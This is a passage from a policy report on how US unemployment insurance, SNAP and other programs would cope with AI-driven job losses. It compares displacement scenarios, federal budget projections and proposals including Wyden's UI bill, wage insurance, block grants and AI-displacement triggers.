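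EB would turn on in very few places. If all 3 million kept looking for work, national unemployment would reach about 5.8 percent. If 1 million of them stopped looking, it would reach about 5.2 percent. Connecticut, which has a total-rate trigger and started at 5.2 percent, could reach the threshold. A state that started at 4 percent could not, even if one of its college towns had lost thousands of jobs, because the triggers use statewide rates.

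The number of these workers who would get SNAP is hard to predict. Ganong and Liebman's estimate that each point of unemployment raises enrollment by 15 percent is far too high for a shock limited to office occupations, because it comes from ordinary downturns, in which many low-wage workers also lose hours. Applied here, it implies almost ten million new participants, or more than three for every displaced worker. Clerks who live alone or are their household's only earner would be the most likely to qualify.

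People who found lower-paid work after a year would owe less tax but get almost no other help to make up for their lost wages. Those still searching after 18 months would be in much the same position as their counterparts in the national wave, but they would be less likely to get a waiver from the SNAP and Medicaid work rules and would probably get less attention from Congress.

### No layoffs and no first jobs

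The hiring collapse most resembles what researchers were seeing in 2026. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers, because people were taking longer to find jobs rather than losing them faster.

The Dallas Fed also finds that layoffs are not the main reason employment is falling among young people in exposed occupations. But it attributes the fall mainly to fewer people going straight from outside the labor force into a job, as new graduates do, and not to the unemployed having more trouble finding work. Kaymak explains unemployment and the Dallas Fed explains employment, so a graduate who hasn't started looking for work affects only the Dallas Fed's result. Under either explanation, few of these young people would have a UI claim.

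AI may not be the main reason the job market for young workers has worsened. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that the decline began before ChatGPT was widely available, as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply. The safety net has the same gap whether the main cause is AI or interest rates.

If each of the million entrants would have earned $50,000 a year, UI would replace about $125 million of their $50 billion in lost annual pay in the middle case. SNAP could replace more, since a single adult with no income can get $306 a month, but a graduate with no UI claim and no exemption could collect it for only three months in a three-year period. Those three months would total $918, less than 2 percent of a year's lost salary. Graduates aged 21 or younger who live with their parents usually couldn't get even that if their parents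 earn a normal salary.

EB would stay off because a million more people looking for work would raise the unemployment rate by only 0.6 percentage points and barely change the insured unemployment rate. State trust funds would look healthy because hardly anyone would be claiming benefits. After 18 months, most of these young people would be relying on their parents, on savings or on jobs well below the ones they had trained for.

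### Slower scenarios and the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues provide the most detailed projections of AI's effect on the federal budget, covering four scenarios over 30 years. They start from the forecasts of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The percentages in the last column show how far federal debt, as a share of GDP, is below CBO's forecast for the same year.

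| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Change in the labor market | Who gets the extra income | Debt reduction after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 point | The top fifth | About 49% |
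| Lasting displacement | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% |

CBO expects debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. A reduction of 49 percentage points would leave it at 126 percent, so AI would slow the rise without reversing it.

Most of the improvement may not happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people already retired, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. But Congress has usually kept much of the budget roughly in line with GDP over long periods, and Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the gain would disappear if it did so again.

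The results are also of little use for estimating the cost of a safety net. In the third scenario, about 3 million people are unemployed or out of the labor force because of AI at any one time, but the estimate leaves out the extra benefits they would claim. It also assumes that other workers make up for the lost labor, so GDP is the same as if nobody had been displaced.

Above all, the job losses are gradual. Unemployment in the third scenario rises by one percentage point over a decade, or about 0.1 points a year. The national wave is 40 times as fast. In the fourth scenario, the two-point rise takes three decades. If national unemployment started at 4 percent, neither rise would bring it to the 6.5 percent that turns on EB. Dynan and colleagues say that faster changes would be more disruptive, so their debt figures do not show the effect of a rapid shock.

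### Could benefits make up for lost spending?

In the national wave, taxes would fall by about $48 billion, at the rates paid by the $1,000-a-week worker in the first section, so displaced workers would lose $224 billion in take-home pay before benefits. In the summer of 2021, people who lost pandemic benefits cut spending by about 52 cents for each dollar lost. If displaced workers did the same, their spending would fall by about $116 billion without UI, and UI would restore only $14 billion of that. Professionals with savings would cut back less at first, but these estimates also exclude layoffs at shops and restaurants caused by the drop in spending.

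Benefits could in principle make up the whole loss. In 2020 the $600 supplement raised unemployed households' spending above its pre-pandemic level. Replacing all the take-home pay lost in the national wave would cost about eight times what UI would pay in the middle case. The government could borrow that much for a year, but borrowing it to offset a permanent fall in demand for clerks would be much harder to justify, especially if the benefits delayed clerks' move into other work.

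Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that benefits alone wouldn't solve the problem, because competition pushes companies to automate more than is good even for their own profits. The numbers below follow the formulas in their model, in which several identical companies sell to the same customers.

Suppose a task costs a firm $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through benefits or a new job, and workers spend half their income on this industry's products. The industry's sales then fall by:

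0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35

If seven firms share the sales equally, the one that automated loses only $5 and gains $65 overall, while the seven together gain just $35. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so a firm stops when the extra difficulty cancels its own gain. It therefore automates nearly twice as much as it would if the firms decided together. A firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals automate.

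More generous UI reduces the problem in this model. If it raised the share of pay that workers recover from 30 to 40 percent, the loss of sales would fall from $35 to $30 per task, but firms would still ignore most of that loss. A universal basic income would support spending without changing the decision to automate, since people would get it whether or not they lost their jobs. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision either, because the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, would fully correct the incentive.

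The argument is logically sound, but the model is a poor guide to how large the problem would be. It has one industry and one period, and in its basic version owners spend none of their profits in that industry. Letting them spend half would narrow the gap between the private and shared gain only from $30 to about $26. A bigger limitation is that firms in the basic model always sell everything they produce. Weaker spending lowers prices and profits but causes no second round of layoffs, and the lower prices let customers who keep their jobs buy more. The model also has no central bank and no boom in spending on new equipment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the problem as a weakness in the economy that could become serious, not as a crisis already under way.

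### What interest-rate cuts can do

In an ordinary recession, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates so that households and businesses borrow and spend more. Lower rates do little to help a clerk whose employer has plenty of customers but has automated the work.

Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said in February 2026 that if AI raised productivity, growth could stay strong while unemployment rose. Cutting rates might then push up inflation without bringing the jobs back, she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Raphael Bostic, then head of the Atlanta Fed, said in an interview relayed by Hoodline's *Atlanta Fed Chief's Stark AI Warning* (2026) that elected officials should respond first, with tools such as jobless benefits and retraining.

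In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) are more hopeful about rate cuts. In their model, automation moves income from workers, who spend everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save much of it. If the central bank does nothing, spending falls, companies invest less, and the economy can shrink even as it becomes more productive. The same technology produces a boom if the central bank cuts rates enough to keep everyone employed.

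Rate cuts alone could fail to maintain full employment for two reasons. At first, employers need fewer workers at existing wages, so full employment requires wages to fall relative to prices. Since employers rarely cut dollar wages, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept more inflation. Later, workers' weaker spending could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, where ordinary rate cuts stop working. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend combining rate cuts with employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor, which reduce the cost of hiring and raise workers' incomes.

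Their model treats all workers as interchangeable, so a displaced clerk can fill any vacancy. This makes rate cuts look more useful than they would be in the occupational shock. Cuts would probably help most in the national wave, where many people would lose jobs because customers had stopped spending. They might also help new graduates a lot if Axios is right that high interest rates caused much of the hiring slump.

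The Fed may have little reason to cut interest rates at first. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reported in August that investment in data centers was pushing rates up and that AI had not yet clearly lowered inflation. In November, members of Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's task force on AI's effects on jobs and rates disagreed about how much employment would change, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

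### Taxes when income moves from wages to profits

Faster growth normally brings in more tax, but the amount depends on who earns the income. In their fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the extra income going to owners of capital. They average a rate of about 10 percent on ordinary new investments with 28 percent on existing assets and unusually high profits, then subtract an allowance for tax evasion. By comparison, households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income.

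If the extra income in that scenario went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, debt after 30 years would be 94 points lower than CBO's forecast instead of 49, and below today's level.

The effect of a single layoff on the federal budget depends on the worker's pay. The $1,000-a-week worker and their employer pay $253 a week in federal income and payroll taxes. If the company replaced the worker with software and the full $1,076.50 it had spent each week on wages and payroll tax became income for owners, a 15 percent tax would raise $161. The government would lose $92 a week, plus any benefits it paid. For a worker who earned too little to owe income tax, the taxes collected before and after the layoff would be almost the same. Dynan and colleagues therefore think the direct revenue loss could be small if most displaced workers were low-paid.

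*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, yet budget deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of the value of output. Tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, while spending on public services keeps pace with it. If governments instead held the quantity of services fixed, deficits would shrink by about 1.5 percent. The study leaves out unemployment and any extra benefits for displaced workers, which would make the deficits worse. The same mechanism applies in the United States, but the numbers don't carry over directly because taxes and public services are different there.

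A rapid shock would also create a timing problem that these long-run estimates leave out. Taxes on wages stop with the last paycheck, but shareholders owe tax on a rise in share prices only when they sell, and a company may spend years recovering the cost of its AI systems before it reports higher profits. The federal government could borrow in the meantime. A state with an income tax could lose revenue, owe more for SNAP and have to borrow for UI in the same year.

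## Proposals to prepare the safety net for AI

People who want to prepare for AI job losses disagree about whether to create a program for workers displaced by AI or to improve the benefits that any unemployed worker can claim. Some critics think both approaches would do harm.

### General aid, new programs or neither

In The Argument, Martha Gimbel, who runs Yale's Budget Lab, argues for repairing UI because nobody knows which occupations AI will hit. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet the job is now more popular than ever. If Congress had created a subsidy for displaced radiologists, it would have gone to the wrong people. UI already operates in every state and pays workers whether they lost their jobs to software, imports or a banking crisis. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise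 calls for more help after job loss "for any reason."

One of Gimbel's readers objected that UI assumes there are jobs to go back to. If AI could do any job more cheaply than a person, Congress would have to drop the time limit and the job-search rule, and then the requirement to have lost a job, turning UI into a universal basic income. But this argument applies only to an economy with almost no jobs left. While most people are still working, a benefit for those who aren't costs far less than a universal basic income, which would cost more than $3 trillion a year if it paid every American adult $1,000 a month.

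Other researchers doubt that UI is the right tool for a lasting change in demand for work. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well. For example, the worker from the first section whose pay falls from $1,000 a week to $750 loses $201 a week after taxes, or more than $100,000 over ten years if the gap lasts. A full 26 weeks of UI at half the old pay comes to $13,000, and the benefits stop when the new job starts.

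Gimbel mostly addresses who should get help, and Monroe addresses what kind of help they need, so Congress could accept both arguments. It could, for example, offer wage insurance to all displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) goes further and calls for a new insurance program, because Congress designed the present system in 1935 and AI now threatens professions that once seemed safe from automation. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty does not justify waiting for better evidence.

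Michael Solon, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, reject the whole effort in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026). They argue that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Some evidence supports them. TAA participants did worse than similar workers in one large evaluation, and many people who went on disability insurance after the China shock never worked again. In a 2024 study by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, low-income people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group.

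That drawback is real but fairly small, and people who received the study's payments didn't have to look for work. When states cut off pandemic benefits in 2021, most people who lost them didn't find a job that summer, even though employers were hiring. The objection is strongest against high benefits that last for years and weakest against wage insurance, which pays only people who have gone back to work.

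### Wyden's bill to expand unemployment insurance

Senator Ron Wyden's bill is mainly a plan to improve UI for everyone, with a smaller program for people displaced by AI. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require every state to do the following by January 2028:

- Offer at least 26 weeks of benefits to everyone who qualifies.
- Pay at least 75 percent of the worker's average weekly wage in their best quarter, up to the state maximum.
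- Set that maximum at two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage or higher.
- Count wages from the most recently completed quarter if the worker wouldn't otherwise qualify.

If a state refused, its employers could lose their credit against the federal unemployment tax, which would then rise from $42 to $420 a year for each worker.

The table shows the total two workers could collect from a full claim. It assumes an average wage of $1,350 a week in Florida. Washington's current maximum benefit implies an average weekly wage of about $1,917 in that state.

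| Old salary | Florida now | Florida under the bill | Washington now | Washington under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $3,300 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $100,000 | $3,300 | $23,400 | $25,012 | $33,228 |

The bill would also help people with short work histories. The graduate who started a first job in July and lost it in early December currently doesn't qualify in either state. Under Wyden's previous bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), they would need only $1,000 in wages in their best quarter and $1,500 in the whole base period, so their wages from July to September would be enough. The new draft also has a section on minimum prior employment.

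Both bills include a federal Jobseeker Allowance for people with no UI claim. Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets the allowance in the earlier version at $250 a week for 26 weeks, adjusted for inflation, minus any UI the person receives. New graduates, freelancers and parents returning to work could claim it if they were looking for a job and their income was below the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax ($184,500 in 2026). When unemployment passed 7.5 percent, people with documented self-employment income could get a supplement to replace about three-quarters of what they used to earn.

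In the hiring collapse described earlier, a million graduates could collect up to $6.5 billion from the allowance, or 13 percent of their lost pay, while UI would replace only 0.3 percent in the middle case. But the allowance of $250 a week is below the poverty line even for someone living alone. The program would also be expensive in normal times. About five million unemployed people currently draw no UI. If half of them received the allowance at any given time, it would cost about $33 billion a year, nearly as much as all the regular benefits states paid in 2025.

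The allowance could also attract fraud, as PUA did, because many applicants would have no former employer to confirm their claims. The government could check identities and past income before paying, and a thief would gain far less from $250 a week than from PUA with the $600 supplement. It would be harder to check whether someone who has never had a job is looking for one.

### Earlier and longer extensions

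The 2025 bill would also replace the triggers for Extended Benefits (EB). A state would get 13 more weeks if the three-month average unemployment rate, either its own or the country's, reached 5.5 percent. The 5 percent insured-rate trigger would stay, but without its look-back and with EB recipients counted. More weeks would follow as unemployment rose:

| Three-month average unemployment | Weeks of EB now, with the optional total-rate trigger | Weeks of EB under the 2025 bill |
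|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0 | 13 |
| 6.5% | Up to 13 | 26 |
| 7.5% | Up to 13 | 39 |
| 8.5% | Up to 20 | 52 |

The 2026 draft contains the same group of EB reforms. Blake reports that it would allow 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment, and CBS News describes this as doubling benefits to 52 weeks. In the 2025 bill, though, the 52 weeks of EB came on top of 26 weeks of regular UI, for a total of 78.

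Another new trigger would turn on EB in every state when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. This is the same test as the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed to start payments early in a recession. In the national wave, unemployment would meet this test in March instead of September, so the worker laid off in January would no longer go four months without a check.

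The national trigger would also respond to the occupational shock. If unemployment rose to 5.8 percent, EB would stay on until the rate fell below 5.5 percent. If some displaced workers stopped looking for work and the rate leveled off at 5.2 percent, only the half-point rule would apply, and EB would turn off within about a year. People already receiving EB could then finish their remaining weeks of benefits, whereas under current law everyone loses those weeks as soon as EB turns off.

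A sensitive trigger can go off when there is no recession, as the Sahm rule did in July 2024. Giving 13 extra weeks of benefits to everyone who runs out of UI in a year would cost up to about $10 billion at current benefit levels. That is tolerable for a false alarm, especially since those workers would have been out of work for months. But the cost would recur whenever unemployment drifted up by half a point.

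The 2025 bill would have the federal government pay the full cost of EB. It would also replace 100 percent of wages during a public health emergency or major disaster, but AI layoffs wouldn't ordinarily count as either.

### What the new version adds for AI

The main addition in 2026 is Transition Wages, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes as support for workers displaced by AI while they retrain for better-paid jobs. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call article that says income support could last up to two years. The draft also adds a pilot scholarship program, a rule on how UI counts toward the Earned Income Tax Credit, and a section on what work a claimant may turn down. It postpones most of the deadlines for regular UI from 2027 to 2028, so a wave of layoffs in 2027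 could come before the new rules take effect.

Transition Wages could have the same problem as TAA, because officials may have to decide whether technology caused each layoff. But the consequences would be less serious, because a clerk who couldn't prove that AI caused their layoff would still have 26 weeks of regular UI and perhaps EB.

### Work incentives and state taxes

A 75 percent replacement rate is high enough to affect which jobs people accept. If the $1,000-a-week worker drew $750 in UI, about $680 would remain after income tax. A new job at $750 would leave only about $623, because wages are also subject to payroll tax. The worker would be $57 a week better off on UI until it ran out, before counting commuting costs. This would be common, since many displaced clerks can expect their next job to pay less.

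Supporters can point to the pandemic, when raising benefits by 10 percent lengthened unemployment by only 0.6 to 2.2 percent. By those estimates, raising the replacement rate from 50 to 75 percent would lengthen unemployment by 3 to 11 percent, though the effect would probably be larger in a better job market. Letting workers keep part of their benefit after taking lower-paid work could reduce the effect. The bill would do this for part-time jobs by requiring states to ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit, but its list of provisions doesn't include wage insurance for full-time work.

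The bill's financing is its weakest point. States would still pay for regular benefits from their own employer taxes, and the listed provisions don't raise the amount of wages states must tax. At Florida's current maximum tax, an employer would need 62 years to cover one $23,400 claim, compared with nine years for today's largest claim. Florida would have to raise its taxes a lot or borrow.

A national wave of job losses would make the shortfall much worse. Suppose 70 percent of the 6.8 million displaced workers collected benefits worth three-quarters of their old pay for all 40 weeks they were out of work. Benefits would total about $143 billion, or 53 percent of the pay lost by all displaced workers, compared with $27 billion in the middle case under current law. The first 26 weeks would cost the states about $93 billion, nearly three times what they paid in regular benefits in 2025.

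Wyden has drafted a separate tax on companies that operate data centers to fund aid for workers, and would also end several tax breaks for building data centers. This would raise money from the AI industry without requiring proof that a particular company had displaced a particular worker. But unless Congress gave some of the money to state trust funds, states would still have to pay for higher regular benefits themselves.

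On the five tests, the bill would greatly improve coverage, adequacy and duration. It would make extensions start much sooner and abolish the unpaid first week, but its listed provisions don't address the old computer systems that delay many first payments.

### Transition insurance

Even with better UI, people would still earn less once they found work. The economist Robert Litan has argued for insurance against this loss of pay since the early 2000s. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) presents his new proposal as a way to protect workers from labor market disruption at a price the country can afford.

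In 2005, Litan, Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren proposed insurance of this general kind. Their wage insurance would cover people who lost a full-time job they had held for at least two years. If the new job paid less, the government would pay half the difference, up to $10,000 a year, for as long as two years. They estimated the cost at about $25 a year for each American worker.

Applying the 2005 formula to the occupational shock gives a higher cost. Suppose 3 million people lose jobs paying $40,000, and 2 million of them find new ones paying $30,000. Each of those 2 million would receive $5,000 a year, for a total of $10 billion, or roughly $60 for each person employed in the United States. That is still cheap for insurance against such a large loss, and it would cost less if wage insurance brought people back to work sooner, as it did under TAA.

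The program would cost little partly because its coverage is limited. The million people in the example who found no work would get nothing, and neither would new graduates. The other 2 million would still be $5,000 a year worse off before taxes, then $10,000 worse off once the payments stopped. The payments would last two years, but research on displaced workers has found that their earnings losses last much longer.

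Wage insurance payments could start with a worker's first paycheck at a new job if the old and new employers reported wages quickly, but employers usually report wages to states only once a quarter. Wage insurance is easier to finance than unemployment insurance (UI) because people without jobs don't draw on it, so in a deep slump its costs would rise only as workers found new jobs.

A common objection is that employers might offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the difference. TAA's small program had no such effect, but a national one might, particularly in a town where hundreds of insured clerks applied for the same hospital jobs. Covering half the gap limits this risk, because workers would still keep half of any extra pay they negotiated.

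### A capped block grant

The American Enterprise Institute favors a much cheaper approach. It would leave regular UI in place and merge smaller programs into a block grant, a fixed sum that the federal government gives each state to spend on a broad purpose. States could combine income support, training and help with moving, and a laid-off clerk might deal with one office instead of several. States wouldn't have to prove that AI caused a layoff unless they chose to. Congress would know the cost in advance, which matters when federal debt is already high.

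The problem is what happens when more people need help:

money per person = fixed grant ÷ number of people who need help

A capped grant is not an automatic stabilizer, because its funding does not rise as more people lose their jobs. A grant of $2 billion would provide $5,000 each for 400,000 people. If AI displaced 3 million people, the same grant would provide $667 each. To keep paying $5,000, states would have to turn away 2.6 million people or find another $13 billion themselves while their tax revenue was falling.

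In 1996 Congress replaced an open-ended cash welfare program for poor families with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) and fixed the main grant at about $16.5 billion a year. Inflation has since cut the grant's value by about half. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2009, unemployment roughly doubled and the number of households on SNAP rose by about 45 percent, but the number of families on TANF rose by only about 13 percent. TANF also lets states choose how to use the money, and they have spent most of it on things other than cash aid, such as child care and filling gaps in their own budgets.

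Supporters could reply that Congress can add a reserve for recessions. TANF had a $2 billion reserve, but it ran out during the Great Recession. A reserve would work better if it grew automatically with unemployment, though the program would then no longer be capped.

A block grant could provide broad coverage in ordinary years, since a state could include freelancers and graduates. It could also pay benefits quickly in a state with a good local office. But when many people lost their jobs, the benefits would be too small and end too soon, so a block grant suits a small, steady flow of displaced workers better than a rapid AI shock.

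### Benefits tied to measures of AI displacement

Other proposals would have Congress agree on a response now but start it only if AI did serious damage. OpenAI suggested in 2026 that expanded unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash aid should begin automatically when measures of displacement passed set thresholds, then phase out as conditions improved. Anthropic's October 2025 list of policy ideas also matches the response to the severity of job loss: training grants in nearly any scenario, a version of TAA and taxes on AI use if job losses are moderate, and national investment funds if change is fast.

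Each company's proposal would become an automatic stabilizer only once Congress wrote the threshold, the benefit and the source of money into law. But the approach has a political advantage, because someone who doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment can vote for the plan believing it will never cost anything.

The plan also needs a measure of displacement. The ordinary unemployment rate is easy to use but could miss losses in a few occupations. An alternative would compare occupations that AI can do a lot of with the rest:

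displacement gap = rise in unemployment in exposed occupations − rise in all other occupations

The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people. If 3 million of them lost their jobs and nobody else did, unemployment in those occupations would rise by about eight points. The gap would also be about eight points, well above a threshold of, say, three. The national rate would rise by less than two points.

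But if a recession raised unemployment by four points in every occupation, the gap would be zero and no extra benefits would start, although more than twice as many people would be out of work. The measure would also miss a collapse in hiring, because the government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and new graduates have never had one. The survey covers about 60,000 households a month, so figures for small groups of occupations fluctuate a lot. Averaging over several months would make them steadier but delay the payments.

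The government could reduce these errors by starting benefits when either total unemployment or the displacement gap was high. The first trigger would respond to a general slump and the second to a concentrated shock. If the government then paid all unemployed workers, it would not have to investigate individual layoffs.

A trigger can control taxes as well as benefits. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills 2025) proposes a tax on corporate equity that an index of job disruption would turn on. The proposal expands on a 2021 idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted large companies to pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $25 billion in stock. Such a tax could start before companies reported higher profits or shareholders sold shares, which would solve part of the timing problem with taxing AI's gains.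 But share prices might fall in the same slump that caused the layoffs, and the government would get less if it had to sell the stock quickly.

AI-specific triggers could do very well on speed, because benefits wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act. Coverage, adequacy and duration would depend on which benefits lawmakers attached, and financing on whether the money came from borrowing or a new tax. The main weakness of these triggers is that, with a bad measure, none of the benefits might start in a crisis. Wyden's unemployment triggers are cruder but respond to job losses from any cause, and the half-point rule would detect most shocks large enough to show up nationally.

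### Public jobs, unions and apprenticeships

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would rather pay people to work than give them benefits. Employers owe payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on a robot, and Casar considers this a tax break for automation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and use the money to build housing and infrastructure and provide child care and elder care. Casar's model is the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans in the 1930s.

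Public jobs could reach graduates and freelancers, whom UI doesn't cover, and the work would be useful. But setting up projects takes time, and some displaced accountants would be unable to do construction or unwilling to care for older people. A token tax would raise the cost of AI that creates new products as well as AI that replaces workers, so it is a rough substitute for the tax on each automated task that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

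The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service program. But Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is a bigger obstacle to long-term help than anything in the labor market. Someone could receive 75 percent of their old wage under Wyden's bill and still have to spend a large part of it on their former employer's health plan.

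Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax big technology companies to support an AI Horizon Fund for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Spending from the fund wouldn't depend on mass unemployment, so it could help during a slow decline in hiring that never set off a trigger.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining. This could improve take-up, because union members are already more likely to apply for UI. Union-linked funds run unemployment insurance in Denmark and Sweden. But American unions are absent from most offices where AI is likely to cut clerical jobs. They would need many new staff and strict safeguards for public money before they could serve everyone. Employers would probably oppose the plan, since it also aims to help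 unions recruit.

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, puts training first and calls skills the most powerful defense against technological disruption. Apprenticeships are the most attractive form of training for someone who has run out of savings, because they pay a wage and teach skills that at least one employer wants. But they depend on employers willing to hire beginners, and those employers would be the hardest to find in a hiring collapse.
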